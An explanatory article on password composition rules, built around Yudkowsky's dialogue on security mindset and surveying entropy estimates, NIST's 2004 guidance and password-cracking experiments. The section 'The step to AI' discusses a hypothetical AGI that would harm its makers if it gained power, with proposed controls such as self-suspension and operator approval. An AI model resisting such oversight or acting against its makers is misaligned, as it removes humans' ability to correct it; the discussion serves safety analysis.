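# Password composition rules as Yudkowsky's example of ordinary paranoia versus security mindset

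## What the dialogue says about passwords

A password composition rule requires a password to contain certain kinds of character, typically an uppercase letter, a lowercase letter, a digit and a punctuation mark. Websites and employers impose such rules to stop people from choosing passwords that an attacker would guess early. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, used these rules as an example of caution that feels thorough but leaves the real weakness in place. He contrasted it with a deeper way of thinking that he believes both secure software and safe AI require.

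Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. He and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviewed for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI says its researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

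The password example comes from *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that Yudkowsky posted on the forum LessWrong on 25 November 2017. The text is also on MIRI's site. Its two speakers meet at a conference hotel. Amber is a philanthropist who wants a more reliable Internet, and Coral is a computer security professional who mostly speaks for Yudkowsky.

### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

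Amber begins by doubting that security needs to be a separate subject, since programmers already try to stop their software from misbehaving. Coral replies that a program that takes in one kilobyte can receive about 2^8,000 different inputs, or roughly 10^2,400. Suppose 10^100 of them make the program do something its designer never intended. A billion random inputs per second would not hit one of these before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program can search for one and may find it.

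Coral calls the way of thinking this situation requires the *security mindset*, a term from the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) explained it with a child's ant farm that came with a card for the buyer's address instead of ants. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He suspected that this outlook is much harder to teach than technical knowledge, though he admired a University of Washington course that was trying to teach it. One of its students noticed that she could collect her car from the dealership's service desk by giving only a last name.

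In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, on Princeton CITP's blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that nobody can name a terrible consequence of misdirected ants, but a security expert dislikes the loophole anyway. His own example was companies that wanted no replies to their emails and used a sender address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered it and began receiving their stray mail, including bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by working out in advance what might arrive at that address, but closing the loophole on principle also protects companies that would not have foreseen the problem.

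Yudkowsky quotes both pieces, then makes a distinction that appears in neither and that he says is his own. He uses *ordinary paranoia* to mean imagining attacks, including ingenious ones, and blocking each with a measure that one expects to stop it. Spotting the trick with the ants requires only ordinary paranoia. The deeper skill, which Amber suggests calling *deep security*, is guarding against errors in one's own assumptions. Coral describes any system's security as resting on a story about why the system is safe, and wants that safety-story to contain as few assumptions as possible.

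*Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1979) describes a sensible defense against password guessing that failed because of a false belief about how random the passwords were. In the 1970s, a computer installation stopped letting users choose passwords and issued random ones instead, each made of eight lowercase letters and digits. Trying every such string would have taken 112 years on a PDP-11/70, a minicomputer of the period. But the installation's random-number generator had so few possible starting values that a friendly attacker reproduced every password it could issue in about a minute of machine time.

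### The hidden keys and the hash

Coral's first example is the file a computer uses to check its users' passwords. Early systems stored the passwords themselves in that file and tried to prevent anyone from reading it. Morris and Thompson, who worked on the Unix operating system at Bell Laboratories, recalled how this failed at MIT in the early 1960s. One administrator was editing the password file while another was editing the daily message to users. A software error swapped the two files, and for a while every terminal printed the password file at login.

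Coral says an ordinary paranoid would put the password file in a specially protected part of the disk. Amber proposes to encrypt it. Coral replies that this only repeats the problem, because a computer that can decrypt the file must keep the decryption key somewhere, and an attacker may steal the key as well. Amber thinks stealing both must still be harder than stealing one, particularly if separate pieces of code hide the file and the key. Coral asks why, in that case, they shouldn't use seven keys in seven hiding places.

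Amber finds seven keys silly but can't say why. Coral explains that the chance of an attacker getting the seventh key is not independent of the chance of getting the first two. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has one chance in ten of reading any particular hidden key. If those chances were independent, the attacker would get all seven keys once in ten million attempts. But an attacker who has read both the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, bypassing the code that hides the keys, and can use the same method to read the others. The real chance of losing all seven keys therefore stays close to one in ten. It may even be higher, since each hiding place needs more special code, which may contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

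Coral's own solution is to store no passwords. A *one-way hash* is a function that a computer can easily calculate but cannot feasibly reverse. When a user sets a password, the system hashes it, keeps the result and discards the password. At the next login, it hashes whatever the user types and compares the two results. The idea was old by 2017. Morris and Thompson had called it "the obvious solution" and credited a 1968 book with first describing it.

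Hashing removes an assumption from the safety-story. With hidden keys, the system is safe only if no attacker ever reads the file and its keys, or tricks the computer into decrypting a password, which it has to do regularly. With hashes, the computer can't recover a password, so nobody can trick it into doing so. Coral would still keep attackers away from the file as a second line of defense, in case the hash function has a hidden flaw. A separately stored key can also serve as a second line of defense. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards institute NIST, requires hashing and recommends adding a secret key that is stored elsewhere.

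Coral slightly overstates the protection a hash gives by saying that an attacker who reads the file still cannot produce a password that the system will accept. That is true only of passwords the attacker cannot guess. A thief with the file can use *offline guessing*, hashing one candidate after another and looking for matches, with no login page to limit the number of attempts. Morris and Thompson tried this on 3,289 passwords that users had chosen freely, and a five-minute search through dictionaries and lists of names found about a third of them. *Online guessing*, through the login page, is far slower because the site can delay or refuse repeated attempts.

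How much the difference matters depends on how often thieves steal the file. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, found that offline attacks arise in much narrower circumstances than people generally believe, and in only a minority of the breaches reported at the time. A former security consultant who comments as daozaich beneath Yudkowsky's dialogue gave rough thresholds in bits of entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a random choice, where each added bit doubles the number of equally likely outcomes. The commenter estimated that about 30 bits is often enough against online guessing, but that once someone has stolen the file, any password below 45 bits is lost and anyone with a password below 80 should feel uneasy.

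Coral also recommends *salting* the hashes, in case a weak password has slipped into the system. A salt is a random value that the computer combines with each password before hashing and stores next to the result. Two users with the same password then have different entries, so an attacker can no longer prepare one table of hashed words and use it against everybody. In the Unix scheme, the salt multiplied the work of testing a word against a large collection of passwords by up to 4,096, but Morris and Thompson noted that it didn't make any one particular password harder to find. Salt therefore protects a user who picked "password" less than Coral implies. Even with hashing and salting, much still depends on what users choose, and composition rules are an attempt to control that choice.

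### "rA1nbow!"

The rules come up late in the dialogue, after Amber asks what happens when an ordinary paranoid takes on a job that needs deep security. Coral answers that such people decide bad passwords are the real danger and spend all their time writing ever more clever checks for them. Amber asks whether it is a mistake, then, to check that a user's password isn't "password". Coral replies, "No, shallow defenses are often good ideas too!" This concession is narrower than it might sound, because Amber asked only about refusing one notorious password, and Coral goes straight on to criticize another rule.

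Coral says it is "extremely important" that a password checker not rule out "correct horse battery staple" by requiring at least one uppercase letter, lowercase letter, number and punctuation mark. The designer should try to measure the password's entropy, but the designer Coral criticizes has imagined an attacker guessing "rainbow" and blocked that guess by making the user type "rA1nbow!".

The new password meets all four requirements, but it is still the word "rainbow" with a capital, a digit in place of a letter and an exclamation mark at the end. Coral doesn't explain why that is weak, and probably expects most readers to know the comic strip that the four words come from. xkcd's *Password Strength* (10 August 2011) compares two passwords. "Tr0ub4dor&3" starts from an uncommon word, to which the comic assigns 16 bits. The possible capital adds 1 bit, the usual substitutions 3, the punctuation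 mark 4, the numeral 3, and the unknown order of the last two characters 1. An attacker making 1,000 guesses a second would exhaust the total of about 28 bits in three days. Four random common words come to about 44 bits, which would take 550 years at the same speed. The comic doesn't show how it reaches 44, but the fan-written wiki explain xkcd does in *936*. A random pick from a list of 2,048 words is worth 11 bits, so four picks make 44.

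The comparison holds only under certain conditions. The 550 years assume a thousand guesses a second, the comic's figure for an attack on a weak web service, so they apply to online guessing. By daozaich's rule of thumb, a 44-bit passphrase would fall just short if someone stole the password file. The words must also be chosen at random. According to explain xkcd, "correct horse battery staple" is now among the first things an attacker will try, so Coral's phrase makes sense only as an example of its kind. Memory is another difficulty. On the morning the comic came out, Furlong (2011), in *Today's XKCD is on password strength*, told a cryptography mailing list that the advice was good for a single password but less so for a dozen, and added a scrambled version of the phrase, "correct stable horse battery?"

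Coral gives a related example, the password box that shows only dots. Its designer imagined somebody reading over the user's shoulder. But users who cannot see what they are typing will struggle with a long password, and may type it into the browser's address bar and copy it across, which sends it to the company that provides the search suggestions. Coral wants a checkbox that reveals the text and, for anyone seriously worried about onlookers, a confirmation message to the user's phone. In both examples, the designer guards against one imagined attack but makes it harder for people to choose strong passwords.

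Amber still thinks the difference is one of degree, with some ideas cleverer than others. Coral grants that real categories are fuzzy, but guesses that whoever popularized the mixture of letters, cases and numbers was reasoning differently from whoever first thought of measuring entropy. Coral names neither person and gives no evidence. The Unix history does not fit the guess especially well, because Morris and Thompson worked on both the deep measure, hashing and salting, and a milder rule similar to the composition rule. Their program asked for a longer password when a user typed fewer than six letters all in one case, and it let a password with a wider range of characters be one character shorter.

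Coral criticizes such rules as "shallow". Describing them as "checklist" security is a later interpretation. The word "checklist" does not appear in the dialogue, although a reader, John Maxwell, used it in a comment on security principles in general. Yudkowsky does not cite NIST either, though its current requirements match Coral's views on composition rules and on letting users see what they type.

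### The step to AI

Yudkowsky connects composition rules to AI by analogy. He presents his AI proposals well before Coral reaches "rA1nbow!", and no step in the argument for them depends on passwords. How well composition rules work therefore affects whether they are a good illustration, but has very little bearing on whether the proposals are sound.

Passwords come up when Amber asks whether this way of thinking applies outside computer security. Yudkowsky steps out of character and recalls a conversation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do anything a human can. He had wanted to measure how fast such a system was improving, in case a breakthrough came overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought it unlikely that an AGI would gain power so quickly. Yudkowsky replied that the designer shouldn't have to guess the speed. If a system would hurt people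 if a certain rate of improvement turned out to be possible, its designer has written the wrong code. A better system would measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount, whether that took a month or a millisecond, until a programmer had checked its progress.

Like the move from hidden keys to the hash, this removes a guess from the safety-story. The story still depends on other assumptions, including that the measurement picks up the kind of improvement that matters and that the suspension takes effect. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the system might fail through some other mistake, but considers that a better problem than a system that does harm while working exactly as intended.

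Similarly, he thinks an operator should have to approve each new capability before the system uses it. Relying on the operator to press a stop button when something looks wrong works only if the operator is present, attentive and quick enough to prevent the disaster.

His last proposal goes further. He argues that an AGI that would hurt its makers if it suddenly gained enormous power is already trying, in some sense, to hurt them, and fails only because it lacks the ability. He says designers should never let a system run a search that would do harm if it found what it was looking for. If they instead try to make sure the search finds nothing by closing off one route after another, they are relying on what he calls "clever shallow defenses", the same vocabulary he uses in the password passage.

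Coral's opening arithmetic gives some reason to take the comparison seriously. Coral says there that the attacker matters less than the optimization, in which some systematic force selects for rare outcomes and so reaches states the designer never imagined. A capable AI system searching for ways to achieve a goal could be such a force without any human enemy behind it.

The dialogue connects passwords to AI only at the end, in an exercise. Coral advises writing down the plain factual beliefs on which a system's safety rests, and for a login system reduces them to two figures, the entropy of every password and the number of guesses an attacker can make. Yudkowsky then says that he is attempting something similar for AGI. He wants to get beyond "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" to claims about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's numerical weights step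 by step to reduce its errors. In his example, he accepts that some settings of those weights would work out how to kill the programmers, and the belief to examine is that training can reach only settings with a property that rules those out. He admits that even this version contains too much language about what the designer wants to happen.

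## The theory: entropy and where the rules came from

In 1985, the US Defense Department compared the number of possible passwords with the number of guesses an attacker could make, much as Coral does at the end of the dialogue. In 2004, NIST extended this calculation to passwords that people choose themselves, which gave composition rules their best-known justification.

### The 1985 formula

Brand and Makey (1985), in *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline*, counted the possible passwords, S, by raising the number of symbols in the alphabet, A, to the power of the password's length, M:

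S = A^M

Six letters from an alphabet of 26 allow 26^6 passwords, or about 309 million. If an attacker can make R guesses per unit of time, and the password stays in use for a time L, the chance of a correct guess is

P = L × R / S

An administrator can therefore decide what risk is acceptable and work out how long passwords must be. In Brand and Makey's example, an attacker on a slow telephone connection could make 8.5 guesses a minute, or 12,240 a day. To keep the risk of a correct guess over six months to one in a million, the system needed about 2.24 × 10^12 possible passwords. Nine random letters, eight random letters and digits, or three words picked at random from a list of 23,300 would each provide that many. The three-word method is much like the one xkcd made famous 26 years later.

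The formula for P holds only if every password is equally likely. Brand and Makey knew that users often chose passwords that were easy to guess, so they wanted the computer to generate all passwords. They proposed no composition rule because users would not be choosing their own passwords.

Someone who forgot that condition might arrive at such a rule by counting possible passwords. Eight lowercase letters allow about 2.1 × 10^11, while eight characters from the 94 printable ones on a keyboard allow about 6.1 × 10^15, or 29,000 times as many. But requiring a capital, a digit and a symbol does not make users pick at random from the larger set. Many will start from a word they know and change as little as they can.

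### NIST's schedule

NIST addressed the harder problem of passwords that people choose. Burr, Polk and Dodson's draft *Recommendation for Electronic Authentication* (2004) gave technical guidance to federal agencies whose users log in over a network. NIST published the final version, *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, in June 2004. The 2006 edition kept the substance of its Appendix A, on password strength.

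The appendix begins with the entropy formula that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948. If a password x turns up with probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible passwords. When N passwords are equally likely, this reduces to log₂ N, so eight random keyboard characters have about 52 bits. For passwords that people choose, nobody at NIST knew the probabilities. Burr and his colleagues fell back on experiments in which Shannon had asked people to guess the next character of an English text. The first letter of a text is hard to predict, and later ones become easier. From this they made a schedule:

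- 4 bits for the first character
- 2 bits for each of the next seven
- 1.5 bits for each character from the 9th to the 20th
- 1 bit for each character after that
- 6 bits if a composition rule requires both capitals and non-alphabetic characters
- up to 6 bits if the system checks passwords against a large dictionary, falling to nothing at 20 characters

Applied to Coral's two examples, without a dictionary check, the schedule gives these scores:

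| | "rA1nbow!" | "correct horse battery staple" |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 8 | 28 |
| 1st character | 4 | 4 |
| 2nd to 8th | 14 | 14 |
| 9th to 20th | – | 18 |
| 21st onwards | – | 8 |
| Composition rule | 6 | – |
| Total in bits | 24 | 44 |

The second total matches the comic's 44 bits by coincidence. The comic's figure is based on the number of randomly picked words, whatever their length. NIST's is based on the number of characters, so the phrase would score 41 without its three spaces.

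Burr and his colleagues meant the schedule as a rough average for all the passwords chosen under a given policy, so it gives little information about any single one. But they did suggest that a system could use it to grade each password and accept any that reached a minimum, such as 24 bits, instead of imposing "some arbitrary specific set of rules". They scored "IamtheCapitanofthePina4" at 45 bits. This is close to what Coral asks of a password checker. It would accept "correct horse battery staple" without a capital or a digit, but it would also accept "rA1nbow!", which scores exactly 24 bits.

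The dictionary check might have caught "rA1nbow!", since NIST wanted it to reject simple transformations of any single English word. But the appendix left the details to each system's designer, and the minimum test it specified only converted capitals to lowercase before looking for a match. That would turn the password into "ra1nbow!", which wouldn't be in a list of ordinary words.

The authors also foresaw the weakness that Coral complains about. They expected people to satisfy a composition rule in the most predictable way, often with a capital at the start, a symbol at the end, or an easy substitution such as "$" for "s". So they valued the rule at only 6 bits, whatever the length of the password. Six bits multiply the attacker's work by 64, far less than 29,000. The authors also warned that rules forcing passwords to look highly random would backfire, because people would write the passwords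 down and leave them somewhere convenient.

They also acknowledged that they had little data on what people choose under particular rules, called the resemblance between passwords and English text "a big assumption", and told readers to treat the schedule as a very rough rule of thumb. The password researcher Matt Weir later tested the schedule against leaked passwords and found that it did not match them.

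The schedule also covered only online guessing. At the second of NIST's four levels of assurance, an attacker who knew only the username could have at most one chance in 16,384 of guessing the password during its lifetime. In one example, users chose passwords of at least eight characters, subject to a composition rule and a dictionary check. Under the schedule, such passwords have 30 bits of entropy, so the system could allow up to about 65,000 failed attempts. Much of the protection in this example comes from locking the account for a day after every six failures, which limits an attacker to 4,380 failed attempts if passwords are changed every two years.

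This counts against Coral's guess that composition rules and measuring entropy came from different kinds of reasoning. The most influential document behind composition rules justified them with an estimate of entropy. In Security Boulevard's *New paper on password security metrics* (2010), Weir called NIST's model the theoretical underpinning of most password creation policies. But NIST did not invent the rules. Its appendix says that systems already commonly imposed them, and Morris and Thompson's Unix program had a milder version in the 1970s, so whoever first required a punctuation mark may well have reasoned as Coral supposes.

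### What Burr regretted

In August 2017, three months before Yudkowsky posted the dialogue, Bill Burr, then 72 and retired, told the Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret." According to McMillan's *The Man Who Wrote Those Password Rules Has a New Tip* (2017), Burr had wanted to base his advice on real passwords and asked NIST's computer administrators to see theirs. They refused on privacy grounds and, he recalled, "were appalled I even asked". Under pressure to publish quickly, he relied heavily on a white paper from the mid-1980s.

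McMillan doesn't identify the white paper. Brand and Makey's guideline fits the date, but so does a password standard that NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, issued seven weeks later.

Press coverage made the appendix sound more prescriptive than it was. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*, reported that it recommended changing passwords every 90 days. The appendix doesn't recommend this, and its worked examples use password lifetimes of two years and ten years. It was written for system designers and didn't tell ordinary people to invent strange words. It offered designers several ways to reach a required strength, including long phrases and randomly generated passwords. Many organizations seem to have adopted the composition rule without the caveats.

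Burr himself complained that the rules drive people "bananas" and that people don't pick good passwords whatever you do. Paul Grassi, who led the 2017 rewrite that dropped the requirement for special characters, thought Burr was being too hard on himself, because the document had held up for 10 to 15 years.

Security researchers at University College London were less forgiving. They pointed out on their blog, Bentham's Gaze, that Anne Adams and Angela Sasse had shown as early as 1999 how badly standard password policies suited users. The telecoms company BT had prompted that research because its help-desk costs for password problems were tripling every year. The criticism is fair for anyone who ignored the burden on users, but the 1999 research would not have given Burr the large collection of passwords chosen under different rules that he lacked.

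### Why entropy is not difficulty of guessing

Even with perfect data, an entropy figure would not have told Burr how hard the passwords were to guess. Suppose half the users of a site choose "Password1!", which satisfies every composition rule, and the other half use random strings of 100 bits each. Finding out which half a user belongs to is worth 1 bit. For the first half there is nothing more to learn, and for the second there are another 100 bits, so the entropy is

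1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 51 bits

On paper this is slightly better than giving everybody a random 50-bit password. Yet a single guess opens half the accounts.

Bonneau, in *The science of guessing* (2012), traced the problem to the kind of question an attacker can ask. Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a password if each question can be about a whole set, such as "Is it one of these million?" But an attacker with a login page or a stolen hash can test only one password at a time. Every sensible measure gives the same number of bits when all passwords are equally likely, but when some are far more popular than others, entropy puts no lower limit on the work of breaking a given share of accounts.

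A few very strong passwords can distort the average number of guesses needed to find a password. NIST called a version of this average arguably the most critical measure in its final text, and had admitted in the January draft that it was simply treating Shannon's entropy as if it were this average. Bonneau looked at 32 million passwords that leaked from the gaming site RockYou in 2009, and found that more than twenty users seemed to have random 128-bit strings. Those passwords alone push the average above 2^106 guesses, although no attacker would persist that long.

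Bonneau's alternative starts from what attackers want, which is usually some share of the accounts and not all of them. Put the passwords in order of popularity, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The work needed to break a share α of the accounts is the smallest number of guesses per account, j, for which

p₁ + p₂ + … + pⱼ ≥ α

He also defined a refinement, α-guesswork, which accounts for an attacker moving on from an account as soon as a guess succeeds. In the example of the divided site, breaking half the accounts takes one guess per account, but breaking 60% would take about 2^98 per account, because the attacker would have to start on the random strings. No single figure describes both attacks, and Bonneau recommended looking at the whole curve.

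With Yahoo's cooperation, he applied these measures to almost 70 million users without seeing their passwords. The most common password accounted for 1.08% of users. Yahoo's passwords gave less protection than a random 10-bit string against an online attacker who tries a few popular passwords on many accounts, and about as much as a random 20-bit string against the best possible offline attack. His estimates imply that an attacker who knew the order of popularity could open a quarter of the accounts with about 55,000 guesses each, and half with about two million. Real attackers have to work out that order, so they would do somewhat worse.

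The same study shows why Coral's instruction to "measure password entropy" is difficult to follow. About 42.5% of the passwords in the sample appeared only once, and a larger sample would have included more new passwords and raised the entropy estimate. A more basic problem is that entropy is a property of the whole distribution, while a password checker evaluates one string at a time. The corresponding quantity for one password is its self-information, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that a user chooses it. On the divided site, "Password1!" has 1 bit of self-information and each random string has 101 bits. To score "rA1nbow!" properly, the checker would need a good estimate of how many people choose it.

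Like Coral, an engineer introducing Dropbox's password-strength estimator, *zxcvbn*, wrote in a post that strength is best measured as entropy. NIST has since become more cautious. In its current guidance, it calls the entropy of user-chosen passwords challenging to estimate and relies mainly on length.

### Coral's safety-story in numbers

Entropy works well when a computer chooses the password, and Coral's closing exercise makes most sense for that case. In the dialogue on MIRI's site, the exercise ends with two beliefs: that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion tries. Coral then breaks the second belief into three others, that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and that the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

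This is Brand and Makey's calculation with larger numbers. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so 300,000 connections each making one guess a second produce about 7.8 × 10^11 guesses, just under the trillion. A random 50-bit password is one of 2^50 possibilities, or about 1.13 × 10^15, so the attacker has a 0.07% chance of finding it. The chance is 4.4% for a random 44-bit passphrase like the comic's.

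These figures assume that the one-second limit applies separately to each connection. Brand and Makey had recommended also limiting guesses per user wherever an attacker could easily switch between access points. With one try a second for the whole account, the month allows only 2.6 million guesses, and the chance of guessing the 44-bit passphrase falls to about one in seven million. That change improves security far more than adding 6 bits to the password.

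Suppose someone steals the password file and can test 10 billion guesses a second, a rate chosen only for illustration. The thief would get through Coral's trillion tries in 100 seconds. Trying every 50-bit password would take about 31 hours, and every 44-bit one about half an hour. If a deliberately slow hash function cut the rate to 10,000 guesses a second, the 50-bit search would take more than 3,500 years.

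The passwords are as random after the theft as they were before, so the belief about entropy is still true, but the belief that no attacker can make more than a trillion tries is now false. All three of the statements beneath it describe someone guessing through the login page, which a thief with the file doesn't need. The safety-story again depends on an unwritten assumption that nobody will ever read that file, which is the assumption Coral used hashing to remove.

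## What leaked passwords and experiments show

The 2009 leak of RockYou's passwords provided the data that Burr had wanted in 2004. In 2010, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues used the leaked passwords in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* to study how people use capitals, digits and symbols, and how far an attacker could exploit those habits. They shuffled the list, split it into 32 parts of a million passwords each, and used separate parts for training and testing their attacks.

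### Habits an attacker can learn

Among passwords of at least seven characters that contained a digit, 64% had their digits at the end, 21% were all digits, 6% had them at the start, and 9% used a less obvious pattern, such as "passw0rd". The most common addition was a single "1". An attacker who added "1" to the end of every guess could crack 11% of the passwords that mixed digits with other characters.

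People were just as predictable with capitals. Weir's team extracted the seven-letter strings from passwords that contained a capital, and found that 54% were entirely in capitals and 36% had only the first letter capitalized. Trying only those two forms doubles the number of guesses an attacker makes and covers about 89% of such strings. Symbols varied more, and in its first thousand guesses the attack did much worse against passwords with a symbol than against those with a digit or a capital.

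By these standards, Coral's "rA1nbow!" is an unusually good response to a composition rule. Capitalizing the second letter is not among the ten most common patterns for seven letters, and few people put a digit inside a word. "Rainbow1!" would be more typical and easier to guess.

Weir and colleagues also used the leak to test NIST's 2004 entropy schedule. At NIST's lowest level of assurance, an attacker should have at most one chance in 1,024, or about 0.1%, of guessing a password. For passwords of at least seven characters, the schedule implied that a site could safely allow 64 guesses per account, but 64 well-chosen guesses opened 3.2% of the accounts. For passwords of at least ten characters, the schedule allowed 2,048 guesses, and these opened 7.1%. The longer passwords did worse in this test because the schedule overestimated their strength and so allowed too many guesses.

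A blocklist made passwords much harder to guess. The researchers removed the 50,000 passwords most common in their training data and told the attacker which ones they had removed. The schedule now allowed 4,096 guesses, and with these the attacker opened 0.85% of the accounts. That is still almost nine times NIST's target, but the attacker made 64 times as many guesses as without the blocklist and opened only about a quarter as many accounts.

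Deleting weak passwords from a file isn't quite the same as refusing them at sign-up, because a user whose password is refused will choose another, possibly just as weak. Weir's team expected other passwords to become popular in place of the banned ones.

Composition rules are similarly hard to judge from the RockYou passwords, which came from many sites with no single policy. Most people who used a capital and a symbol had therefore probably chosen to. Those who used capitals also wrote slightly longer passwords and were more than twice as likely to include a symbol, perhaps because they were more careful. To learn how a rule affects everyone else, someone has to impose it on them.

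### Passwords made under a rule

Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues tested password policies in an experiment published in 2012 as *Guess again (and again and again)*. They recruited 12,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and assigned each of them a password policy. Most had to imagine that an attacker had broken into their email provider and that they needed a new password.

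The researchers then calculated each password's guess number, the number of guesses a particular cracking method would make before reaching it. Their main method, which Weir had helped develop, learns common patterns from known passwords and tries the most likely combinations first. For the most powerful version of the attack, they trained the method on leaked passwords, dictionaries and a sample of passwords from each group in the experiment, and followed it to 50 trillion guesses.

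| Policy | NIST score | Cracked at 1 billion guesses | Cracked at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 characters | 18 bits | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| At least 8, with a very large blocklist | 24 bits | 2.9% | 31.0% |
| At least 8, with four character types and a dictionary check | 30 bits | 1.4% | 26.4% |
| At least 16 characters | 30 bits | 9.5% | 14.6% |

The large fall from 40.3% to 1.4% could partly reflect a dictionary check, which the group with the composition rule also had. Another group had the same dictionary check without the rule, and significantly more of its passwords were cracked at a million, a billion and a trillion guesses. In this experiment, then, requiring four character types protected people more than the dictionary check alone did.

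NIST's schedule gave the four-type rule and the sixteen-character rule the same score, but the four-type rule resisted guessing better at a billion guesses, and the sixteen-character rule did better at a trillion and beyond. The schedule was still correct as a rough ranking. By the end of the attack, the 30-bit policies had held out best, followed by the 24-bit and then the 18-bit policies.

Kelley and colleagues also measured the bias in leaked data. In their other groups, which were not given the four-type rule, 206 passwords happened to satisfy it. Another pair of attacks cracked an average of 25.8% of these, compared with 40.9% of the passwords people had made under the rule. Selecting passwords that satisfy the rule from a leak therefore tends to overestimate how well the rule works.

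Part of the four-type rule's advantage came from the attacker having seen few passwords made under it. Adding a large cracking dictionary and sample passwords from the experiment to the training data nearly doubled, on average, the share of passwords cracked under the three strongest policies, but helped much less against the weaker ones.

### Length, and what to add to it

Two years later, *Can Long Passwords Be Secure and Usable?* (Shay, Komanduri and colleagues, 2014) compared the same four-type rule with seven policies that required longer passwords, using data from 8,143 people. Passwords made under the four-type rule, again with a dictionary check, resisted the first million guesses well, but their resistance then fell quickly. By about 1.2 trillion guesses, they were significantly weaker than those made under five of the seven alternatives.

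The four-type rule also drove away the most participants. 17% gave up before finishing the first session, compared with 5.5% of those who only had to type twelve characters.

When a policy required only sixteen characters, some people chose "passwordpassword". A million guesses cracked significantly more passwords under each of the three length-only policies than under the four-type rule. A site worried mainly about online guessing would therefore have been better off with the four-type rule than with only requiring sixteen or even twenty characters.

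The strongest policy in the experiment combined the two approaches, requiring sixteen characters and at least three character types. It would have rejected "correct horse battery staple", which has only lowercase letters and spaces. The policy was also demanding, and 60% of its users wrote down or stored their password.

The runner-up policy required sixteen characters and at least two words separated by something other than a letter, so it would have accepted Coral's phrase. About a third of its users chose three words, and only 2.6% of those passwords were cracked, compared with 8.5% of the two-word ones. The users picked their own words, so the comic's figure of 11 bits per word, which assumes random choice, doesn't apply. The result still gives some support to passphrases as a policy.

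### The advantage disappears

By 2019 the four-type rule no longer seemed to help. For *Practical Recommendations for Stronger, More Usable Passwords* (2020), Tan, Bauer and colleagues ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk, with about 4,000 people creating passwords in each. They counted how many passwords could be guessed within a million tries, a rough limit for online attacks, and how many within 100 trillion, to represent an attack by a thief who has the password file.

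| Policy | Cracked at 1 million | Cracked at 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| At least 8 characters | 6.3% | 48.2% |
| At least 8, three character types | 4.5% | 44.8% |
| At least 8, four character types | 5.4% | 48.4% |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| At least 8, blocklist of leaked passwords | 0.7% | 43.0% |
| At least 8, four character types, same blocklist | 3.1% | 50.6% |
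| At least 12, minimum strength of 10 billion guesses | 0.3% | 19.8% |

Passwords made under the three policies in the first experiment did not differ significantly in strength. The gap in Kelley's results seems to have closed because passwords made without the rule had become harder to crack and passwords made with it had become easier. The comparison is rough, because Kelley's four-type group also had a dictionary check and Tan's did not.

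Tan and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, more users had started using all four character types voluntarily. When an earlier study asked only for eight characters in 2010, 4% of the passwords contained all four types, compared with 48% in 2019. Second, cracking methods had improved, mostly against passwords with three or four character types.

The first reason depends partly on the sign-up page. Everyone in Tan's experiments saw a colored strength bar and advice on improving their password, and the researchers found that such meters encourage people to mix character types. On a site without such a meter, the rule might still do some good.

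Blocklists worked, but only when the researchers configured them carefully. Rejecting passwords that matched any of about 96,000 common leaked passwords, ignoring capitalization, made no significant difference. The same list became effective when the checker removed digits and symbols before comparing, which turns "Rainbow1!" into "rainbow". A password like "rA1nbow!" might still get through, because it becomes "ranbow". Exact matching also worked with a huge list, and Tan's had 555 million entries. The strictest version rejected any password that shared five consecutive characters with an entry on the shorter list. It produced strong passwords, but about a quarter of the participants left before finishing the first session.

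Adding the four-type rule to the huge blocklist made passwords significantly weaker (see the second half of the table). Tan and colleagues suggest that weak passwords with all four character types appear less often in leaks, so the blocklist misses more of them, but they say this needs further research. With the shorter list and the stripping method, passwords were about equally strong with and without the rule.

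Their preferred policy drops both the rule and the blocklist. A neural network trained on leaked passwords runs in the user's browser and estimates how many guesses it would take to crack a new password. The site rejects the password if the estimate is too low. For valuable accounts, they recommend at least twelve characters and an estimate of at least 10 billion guesses. Of the people who tried this policy, 28% found creating a password difficult, compared with 31% under the four-type rule in the first experiment. Weir's team had proposed something similar in 2010, using the probabilities from their own cracking program.

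This check is the closest thing in the research to Coral's advice to measure a password's entropy. It avoids the main difficulty with that advice by estimating how many guesses an attacker would need for each password. An attacker who has the same network can skip every password it would have rejected, but Tan and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks quickly as the attacker makes more guesses.

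Recent work has mostly studied other questions. For *Optimizing Password Cracking for Digital Investigations* (2025), researchers wanted to study the three-word passwords that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends. They found no existing collection, so they had participants create some. The same participants also created passwords under three composition rules. All three rules required both capital and lowercase letters, so the study doesn't compare them with having no rule.

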